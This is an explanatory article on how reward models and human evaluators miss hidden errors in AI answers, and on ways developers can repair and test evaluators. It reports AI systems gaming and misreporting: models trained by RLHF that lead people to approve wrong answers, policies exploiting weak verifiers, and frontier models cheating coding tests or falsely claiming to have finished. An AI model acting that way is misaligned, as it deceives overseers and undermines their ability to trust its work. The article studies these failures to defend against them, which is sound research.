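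Evidence from scientific hypotheses is more mixed. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) tested a system that had been optimised for a judge's score, using claims about neural network designs whose performance is known. When the system used Claude Opus, 52% of its claims of one common type were true, compared with 89% when Opus generated hypotheses directly. With a GPT model, the gap was smaller, at 62% and 66%. The researchers stress that these results come from a single system and a single optimisation run. They also found that ordinary selection among hypotheses raised the share that were true.

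### Whether training makes people approve more wrong answers

These experiments measure how well a policy exploits an automated score. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people are fooled too. Models were trained either to answer two-choice questions about stories averaging 5,000 tokens and argue for their answers, or to write short programs. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each argument, with the story available. For the programs, 10 evaluators had ten minutes to judge each one and could run it. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

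| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed, so the extra approval mostly went to wrong answers. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the result.

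The programming results come closest to the selection effect in the example. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. Some passed every test an evaluator had written but failed on other inputs.

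Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, trace much of this result to the training set-up. They began investigating after they reran the question-answering experiment and the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The code cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the policy, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, without any of the story.

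They then repeated the training with the reward based on Chatbot Arena. This time they used Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2, gave both models the full story, and asked the policy to explain its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, or from 36% to 70% according to the appendix. In the original set-up, accuracy after training was about 50%, the same as guessing.

When Fluri and colleagues kept the new model but again cut the stories short for the policy and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They say this was not reward hacking, which they define as rising reward with falling accuracy. By a looser definition it was, because the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, which resembles what Wen and colleagues reported. The comparison also shows that access to the full story accounted for most of the improvement.

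According to the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often have to judge without seeing everything. Their first author added that judges in an earlier experiment on debate had not seen the full story either. Fluri and colleagues respond that those judges had other sources of information and that the original paper never mentions the missing text.

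The dispute is partly about which situation the experiment represents. A reward model that is not given the story cannot penalise false claims about it, so training against that model can only reward plausibility. The original result is relevant wherever evaluators lack the evidence, but it only weakly supports the claim that ordinary training has this effect, because developers normally try to give reward models the text they need to check claims.

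The critique does not refute all of the original work. Fluri and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward, although that reward model also lacked the story. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but they did not rerun the training. The human evaluators did approve more wrong answers from the trained models. It is still uncertain how often a properly built training process would produce such answers.

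### When errors become rare

If training does make flawed answers less common, reviewers have less reason to object to any particular answer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formula for the best threshold. An evaluator should object when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed answer as from a sound one, where

β = [P(sound) / P(flawed)] × [(value of passing a sound answer + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)].

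With equal stakes, the second bracket is 1, and β is simply the number of sound answers for every flawed one. For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a level of evidence x is e^(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β and solving for x gives the threshold, and the hit rate that follows is

H = Φ(d′/2 − ln β / d′).

The next table applies this to the sensitivities of the invented evaluator, which were 2.93 for conspicuous flaws and 1.03 for subtle errors.

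| How common the flaw is | β | Conspicuous flaws caught | Subtle errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 answer in 2 | 1 | 93% | 70% |
| 1 answer in 5 | 4 | 84% | 20% |
| 1 answer in 100 | 99 | 46% | almost none |

The evaluator's ability to detect flaws is the same in every row. When subtle errors are rare and the evidence for them is weak, almost every objection would be wrong, so an evaluator makes the fewest mistakes by approving nearly everything. Evaluators who are scored or paid by the number of correct verdicts have an incentive to do this.

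When an answer recommends a dangerous dose, missing the error is worse than raising a false alarm, so the two should not be weighted equally. If a miss matters 99 times as much, β returns to 1 and the evaluator should catch 70% of subtle errors, even if only one answer in 100 contains one. But it would also flag 30% of sound answers, or about 43 for every error it caught. Higher stakes can justify this stricter review, but reducing the false alarms without missing more errors would require better detection.

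People miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in 50% of the images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1%. An observer with a d′ of 2.93 who minimised mistakes would also miss 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, but 54% at 1%. If the participants were about as sensitive as that, their miss rate rose only about half as much as it would have if they had minimised mistakes.

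Training and experience don't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which radiologists and airport security officers also missed targets more often when they were rare. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people find rare ones, as the stakes in the formula would suggest, but how common a target was mattered more than its reward.

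A shift in the threshold may not be the only reason people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the misses as threshold shifts, whereas Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute them mainly to lapses of attention. For reviewers of AI answers, changing the stakes could correct a threshold that is too high, but a reviewer whose attention has drifted needs shorter sessions or more varied work.

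All of these experiments used visual search, so the effect on people reading text could be larger or smaller. If labellers were affected to the same degree, they would notice a flaw 93% of the time when it was common but only 70% of the time when it was rare. By the earlier formula, the next reward model would then learn a penalty of 1.73 for the flaw instead of 3.32, so a flaw that training had nearly eliminated could become more common again.

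### Whether the surviving errors are the hardest to catch

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI systems that do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Much of this work consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding what a safety experiment on one model implies about another.

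They argue that if developers train research agents on human approval, the agents will learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice and keep making the ones that reviewers miss. The errors left in the research will therefore be those that later reviewers are least likely to catch. In many fields, follow-up work eventually exposes such mistakes. They argue that in alignment research, the first sign of a mistake could be the deployment of a dangerous system that everyone believed to be safe. The argument doesn't depend on the agents intending to deceive anyone.

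The paper presents no experiment of its own on this point, but simple arithmetic supports part of the argument. Suppose a body of work contains 100 errors, and each error's chance of being noticed by a reviewer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. That chance is the same for every reviewer, reviewers notice errors independently, and each round of review removes the errors that are noticed.

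| | No earlier review | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Errors remaining | 100 | 11 |
| Errors the next reviewer notices | 50 | 1 |
| Errors the next reviewer misses | 50 | 10 |

After eight rounds, the average remaining error has only a 10% chance of being noticed, down from 50%, because the surviving errors are the hardest to catch. The work has still become more reliable, since the number of errors the next reviewer misses has fallen from 50 to 10. But the reviewer's impression of the work has become less reliable, because the number of noticed errors has fallen by a factor of about 45 while the total number of errors has fallen by a factor of nine.

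Bowkis and colleagues are especially concerned about this kind of overconfidence because developers would use the research to estimate whether a new model is safe. But the stronger claim, that AI-generated research would contain more undetected errors than human research, holds only if training creates new hidden errors or AI systems start with so many that more remain after review than in comparable human work. Human researchers also adapt to reviewers, so the comparison depends on how much more strongly training selects for approval.

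The experiments suggest that whether training creates new hidden errors depends on whether the policy can get the answer right and the evaluator can see that it is right. With the full story available, the policy in the repeated question-answering experiment raised its reward by becoming more accurate. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, where the verifier was weakened, the policy raised its reward while its true score fell. On hard-to-supervise tasks, the evaluator by definition cannot see whether an answer is right, which makes the argument of Bowkis and colleagues more plausible for those tasks than for mathematics or programming with thorough tests.

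The paper also cites AI developers' results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures support the idea that misconduct increases when honest success is impossible, but they don't show that the misconduct is hard to spot. The paper acknowledges that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

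A direct test would use completed research whose correct conclusions are known to the experimenters but not to the agents or reviewers. Experts with unlimited time would count all the errors in the agents' work before and after training on human approval, and ordinary reviewers would mark the errors they noticed. If reviewers noticed a smaller share of the errors after training, then training would have left the less noticeable ones, as the argument predicts. But only a rise in the number of errors reviewers missed per piece of work would show that training on approval had made the research less reliable.

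## Reducing the gap and testing whether the repair worked

A reward model can penalize hidden errors too lightly for several reasons. A developer should find the cause first, because a repair aimed at the wrong one will do little. For example, better labels don't help an evaluator that has no access to the source.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers miss the errors | Labellers who know about the errors choose differently | Help labellers find errors |
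| The reward depends on surface cues | Harmless rewording changes the ranking | Train the reward model to ignore such changes |
| The reward hardly responds to content | Changing a fact barely lowers the reward, even after training on good labels | Train on planted errors or revise the rubric |
| The evidence is missing | A judge does much better with the source | Supply the source or use an automatic check |

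### Critics that help labellers

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to point out problems in code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's programs and described each bug as a code reviewer would. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the program, and CriticGPT learned from the rankings through reinforcement learning.

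The contractors knew where the bugs were, so they could tell which critiques had found them. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse.

CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than human reviewers, who typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On natural bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Labellers had already found these bugs, so the result doesn't show how well CriticGPT finds natural bugs that people miss.

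McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second labeller who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second labellers who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so the difference overstates how much the critiques helped.

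Critics also report bugs that don't exist, and these false alarms can cancel the benefit. Suppose labellers object to a share H of flawed answers and a share F of sound ones. They choose the answer without an objection, and guess if they object to both or neither. The sound answer then wins with probability (1 + H − F)/2, and the reward drop becomes

d = ln((1 + H − F)/(1 − H + F)).

A critic that raises H from 20% to 50% without false alarms raises the reward drop from 0.41 to 1.10. If it also makes labellers object to 30% of sound answers, the drop stays at 0.41. In McAleese and colleagues' experiment, people working with CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than people working without it. The researchers did not train a policy on the improved labels, so they did not measure the effect on rewards.

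OpenAI's later code reviewer can also read the whole code repository and run programs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that these abilities helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms, a combination that greater strictness alone could not have achieved. Programmers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, although this figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

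OpenAI tunes this reviewer to comment only when it is fairly sure, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. OpenAI accepts more false alarms from the checks it uses in training, but these can also do harm. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, policies trained against a very strict judge withheld many correct answers.

Help from a model can also make people worse at catching that model's mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet or worked through subtasks that Gemini had mostly filled in. The table shows how often the majority of three people was right.

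| | Alone | With Sonnet's candidates | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. A reward model trained on such labels would tend to miss the same errors as the assistant. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect, and their assistants proposed answers instead of criticising them. A critic may therefore do less harm, but its developer should separately measure labellers' accuracy on the errors the critic misses.

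### Lie detectors that choose what experts check

Experts catch more errors than ordinary labellers but cost too much to check everything. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested a way to direct experts to the most suspicious answers, called SOLiD. It has four steps:

1. Train a simple classifier to recognise lies from a language model's internal activations, using answers already labelled truthful or deceptive.
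2. Run this detector on every answer in the preference data.
3. Send flagged answers to an expensive, reliable labeller and the rest to a cheap one.
4. Train a reward model on the labels, then train the policy against it.

They simulated both labellers. The cheap one preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, while the reliable one preferred a flagged lie only 12% of the time. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of the trained policy's answers for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. This share clearly fell with model size when detectors caught at least 80% of lies, though the largest model had only one run. Larger models had better detectors and also lied less before reinforcement learning began, so the trend has more than one cause.

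A cheaper variant marks flagged answers as bad, so it needs no reliable labeller during this stage. It did about as well, with an undetected-lie rate of roughly 10–20% when the detector caught at least 90% of lies.

The detector's main weakness is checking answers that differ from its training data. In their summary of the work, Hollinsworth and colleagues give false-alarm rates for detectors set to catch 90% of lies. The last column converts these rates to d′.

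| Model and detector's training data | Truthful answers wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, same dataset | 0.3% | 4.0 |
| Llama, other datasets | 3.7–14% | 2.4–3.1 |
| Qwen, same dataset | 1.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen, another dataset | 43–67% | 0.8–1.5 |

With the last detector, experts would have to read about half of all truthful answers, which removes most of the savings. Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to invest first in varied, representative training data for the detector.

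SOLiD also targets lies, which are only some of the errors that labellers miss. A model that has learned the wrong year for Panadol's launch is not lying when it gives that year, so its activations may show nothing unusual. In the experiments, a reader could always identify the lies from the conversation, so the results don't show how well the method works on errors that require outside knowledge to detect.

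### Equal scores for equal meaning

When a reward model relies on wording or layout, developers can train it to ignore changes that don't matter. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) first measured this reliance by applying 28 harmless changes to answer pairs from the original RewardBench, such as paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and shorter variable names in code. Most of the changes affect both answers alike, so the better answer should still score higher.

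In the benchmark's mathematics questions, every correct solution put its result in a box, while every wrong one put it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case, so part of the original accuracy came from recognising the format.

To repair this, the researchers had a language model paraphrase each training answer y into y′ and trained the reward model to minimise

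(r(y) − s)² + 10 · (r(y) − r(y′))²,

where s is the human rating. The first term keeps the reward close to the rating, and the second penalizes any difference between the answer and its paraphrase.

| Questions | Accuracy on original pairs, ordinary → repaired | Accuracy on changed pairs, ordinary → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
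| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues report that the repair roughly halved the accuracy lost on difficult chat questions, from 16.6 points to 8.7. About half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On safety questions, all of the improvement did, because the repaired model was less accurate on both versions. The repair still helped when the reward model chose the best of 64 answers. A language-model judge preferred the repaired model's choices to the ordinary model's in up to 59% of comparisons.

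This training can remove a bonus for style, as the extra training pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did, but it doesn't add a penalty for errors and could reduce the one the reward model already gives. If the paraphrasing model accidentally changes "4 g" to "6 g", the second term trains the reward model to score the two limits equally. *DynaCF* (2026) alters its training answers with fixed rules instead of having a language model rewrite them freely, which should make such accidents easier to prevent.

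Teaching both lessons together is safer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains on pairs of answers in which a language model has improved or worsened one answer in a single respect. It also pairs two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels them a tie. A reward model that favours bullet points then learns not to reward them when the content is irrelevant.

### Training on planted errors

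If the reward hardly responds to content even when the labels are good, the training data may contain too few pairs that differ only in accuracy. Planting errors produces such pairs with reliable labels, because the developer knows which answer is wrong.

*SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a policy, without a reward model. The policy rewrote good answers to include factual mistakes, faulty logic or invented information. Training then made the original answers more likely and the corrupted ones less likely. For comparison, other copies of the policy learned from the ordinary rejected answers in the same dataset.

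| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary rejected answers | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 42.4 | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 47.2 | 46.8 | 56.5 |
| Llama3-8B, truthfulness | 36.2 | 38.9 | 55.0 |
| Llama3-8B, mathematics | 28.0 | 28.1 | 25.8 |
| Llama3-8B, varied reasoning | 68.5 | 67.6 | 62.9 |

Truthfulness improved greatly for both models, but Llama lost accuracy in mathematics and reasoning. In a separate experiment, training on answers with many errors raised the average across all tests the most, from 64.3 to 68.5. Answers with only a few errors raised it to 66.4, and almost entirely wrong answers raised it to 64.4. The gains from answers with many errors don't guarantee better detection of a single wrong word.

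A developer could train a reward model on the same kind of pairs. But if each flawed answer were paired only with a sound one, the model would not learn which errors are worse, because the sound answer would be preferred whether the error was a wrong year or a dose ten times too high. The training data also needs pairs in which both answers are flawed, labelled by people who know about both flaws.

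A planted reasoning mistake is more realistic if the later steps follow from it. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) plants an error in one step of a symbolic argument and uses a program to recompute every step after it. The step-level reward model therefore can't find the error just by noticing that the later steps contradict it.

The training objective may also need to directly reward catching errors. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) trained generative reward models to judge answers sentence by sentence. It measured their detection of false sentences with an F1 score, which combines the share caught with the share of flags that are correct. This score rose steadily when training gave extra reward for catching false sentences and a penalty for missing them, and it declined in the two variants without this incentive. An F1 score can rise because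 a model flags more sentences, so some or all of the improvement may come from greater strictness.

### Searching for answers the reward model misjudges

Developers can also use the reward model to find its own weaknesses. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes a method for this called REFORM. A policy trained to write good answers proposes several likely next words, and REFORM picks one that keeps the reward low. Repeating this step produces an answer that should be good but scores badly. A policy trained on reversed preferences similarly produces bad answers that score well.

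REFORM generates new answers from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best, keeps those that the model ranks wrongly, and retrains the model on them with the correct labels. This added about 10% to the training data. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance.

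The repaired reward models generally withstood added length, repetition and misspelled harmful words better, but did slightly worse with capital letters. None of these tests involved a false statement. Using REFORM for factual errors would also require someone to label each new answer by checking it against a source before retraining. REFORM relies on a well-trained policy to write good answers, but such a policy can state a wrong date, and retraining would then reward the error.

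### Rubrics revised until they catch the flaw

If a judge follows a rubric, the developer can change the rubric without retraining the judge. *Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the better and worse answers in 1,000 pairs and turn the defects it found into 201 mutation operators. For each new task, the system writes a rubric and a reference answer, then plants suitable flaws in copies of the answer. It revises the rubric if a flaw lowers the total score by less than 8 points out of 100 and doesn't lower any single item's score by 2 or more points out of 4. It keeps the revision only if the same flaws lower the score more under the new rubric.

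In one example, one version of a tahini recipe falsely claims that toasting sesame seeds removes all their oil. The first rubric covered the ingredients and the steps, and both this version and the original scored 100. After the system added an item about false claims, the flawed version scored 87.5 and the original still scored 100.

Having the right rubric item is not always enough. In another example, the answer multiplied 130 by 60 and got 78,000 instead of 7,800. The rubric already required correct arithmetic, but the judge gave full marks. It detected the mistake only after the revised item required it to check the intermediate calculations.

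Across 703 tasks and two judges, *Mubric*'s rubrics identified the better answer 57.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the best existing method. Results below 50% probably reflect ties counted as failures. *Mubric* used GPT-5.4, a stronger model than either judge, for some steps, which may explain part of its lead.

The tasks include 129 chat questions from RM-Bench, whose wrong answers contain planted factual errors. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, accuracy on these questions rose from 39.5% with the first rubric to 42.6% with the revised one, a gain of only four questions. Asking the same model to improve the rubric without showing it any missed flaws lowered accuracy to 38.0%. Seeing the missed flaws therefore seems to help the model revise the rubric, but the evidence that this makes the judge better at detecting factual errors is weak.

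### The acceptance test

*Mubric* retests each revised rubric on the flaws that prompted the revision. This shows whether the revision worked as intended, but not whether the judge now catches other errors. Before adopting any of these repairs, a developer should test it on material that wasn't used to develop it, and should set the conditions for adoption before seeing the results.

| Test material | Problem it can reveal | Condition for acceptance |
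|---|---|---|
| Mutation types left out of the repair | The evaluator learned only the planted types | d′ for serious hidden errors clearly rises |
| Natural errors, each with an expert's correction | The evaluator relies on traces of planting | d′ clearly rises here too |
| Control edits | The evaluator only became stricter | False alarms stay below a fixed limit |
| Ordinary preference pairs | The repair did general damage | Accuracy falls by no more than a fixed amount |
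| Answers from a policy trained on the repaired score | The policy exploits remaining weaknesses | Fewer serious errors go undetected than with the old score |

Holding out mutation types means keeping whole operators out of the repair. If the repair used wrong names and numbers, the test might use reversed conditions and missing warnings. The test also needs natural errors, because *RewardBench 2* found that these are harder for reward models than induced ones.

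The people who label the test answers should not have seen suggestions from the system under test. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), language models scored significantly better against labels from people who had reviewed model suggestions than against independent labels.

The developer should also check which penalty changed. The gap between visible and hidden flaws can close because the reward model penalizes hidden errors more or because it penalizes visible flaws less. For example, training the model to ignore typing errors could close the gap without increasing the penalty for any false statement. The results should therefore include both reward drops. They should also include the spread of the control edits, because a repair that doubles every difference in reward makes both drops larger without improving detection.

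Suppose a developer repairs a judge by training it on wrong names and numbers. In this hypothetical test, each group has 200 flawed answers and 200 control edits. In every group, the judge wrongly flags 8% of the control edits before the repair and 20% afterwards.

| Errors in the test | Caught before | Caught after | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types used in the repair | 35% | 85% | 1.02 | 1.88 |
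| Unseen types | 35% | 55% | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Natural errors | 25% | 42% | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The hit rate rises in every row, but d′ rises only for the error types used in training. For unseen types, the developer could have got the same result without training by making the old judge flag edits more readily. If it had also flagged 20% of control edits, it would have caught 57% of these errors.

The repair also creates a lot of work reviewing false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 answers contain an error of an unseen type, the repaired judge catches about 10 more of them but wrongly flags 114 more answers. The developer should reject the repair. With 200 answers of each kind, the change in d′ has a margin of error of about 0.4, so a small real improvement is possible, but showing it would take a larger test.

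Passing the tests on fixed answers isn't enough, because training a policy changes which errors appear in the answers being scored. The developer should train one copy of the policy on the old score and another on the repaired score, with several runs of each. Both should move equally far from the starting policy, since a policy that has changed less has had less opportunity to exploit the score. Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled this distance by keeping the KL divergence close to 0.15 in all their runs.

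Experts with access to sources should then count the serious errors in each policy's answers to new questions and record which ones the evaluator missed. The developer should accept the repair only if it leaves fewer missed errors per answer, because a higher reward or fewer complaints could just mean that the errors have become harder to find. The developer should also remeasure the evaluator's d′ on these answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues did a similar check by retraining their detector on the trained policy's activations, and found that the rates of undetected lies stayed the same, within the variation between runs.

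### When to replace the learned score

Some errors don't need a better reward model, because a program or a source can settle whether the answer is right.

Unit tests should determine correctness when a program has clearly specified behaviour and the tests cover it. But *Aletheia* (2026) notes that programs with suitable tests are scarce even in curated competition datasets, and that automatically generated tests often have gaps. Developers can measure those gaps with mutation testing, which makes small changes to a program and checks whether the tests detect them. If the tests miss many of these changes, they need more work before they can replace the learned score.

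A proof checker should determine whether a formal proof is valid, because even the best judge in *FormalRewardBench* was far less reliable than Lean's checker. But the checker doesn't test whether the formal statement expresses the original question, so a person or a judge still has to compare the two.

Source lookup is the right choice when correctness depends on a document, a database or recent events. A program could extract the daily limit from the paracetamol answer and compare it with the official product information. If a claim is too complex for direct comparison, a judge can read the relevant passage. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) found that language models judged the factual accuracy of text continuations better when they also saw the original continuation. The source has to be current, or the check will penalize correct answers and approve outdated ones.

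A learned score is still useful for clarity, tone and relevance, but developers should use it to rank only the answers that pass the check, and give the lowest reward to any answer that fails. If they added the learned score to the result of the check instead, a bonus for style could outweigh a failure.
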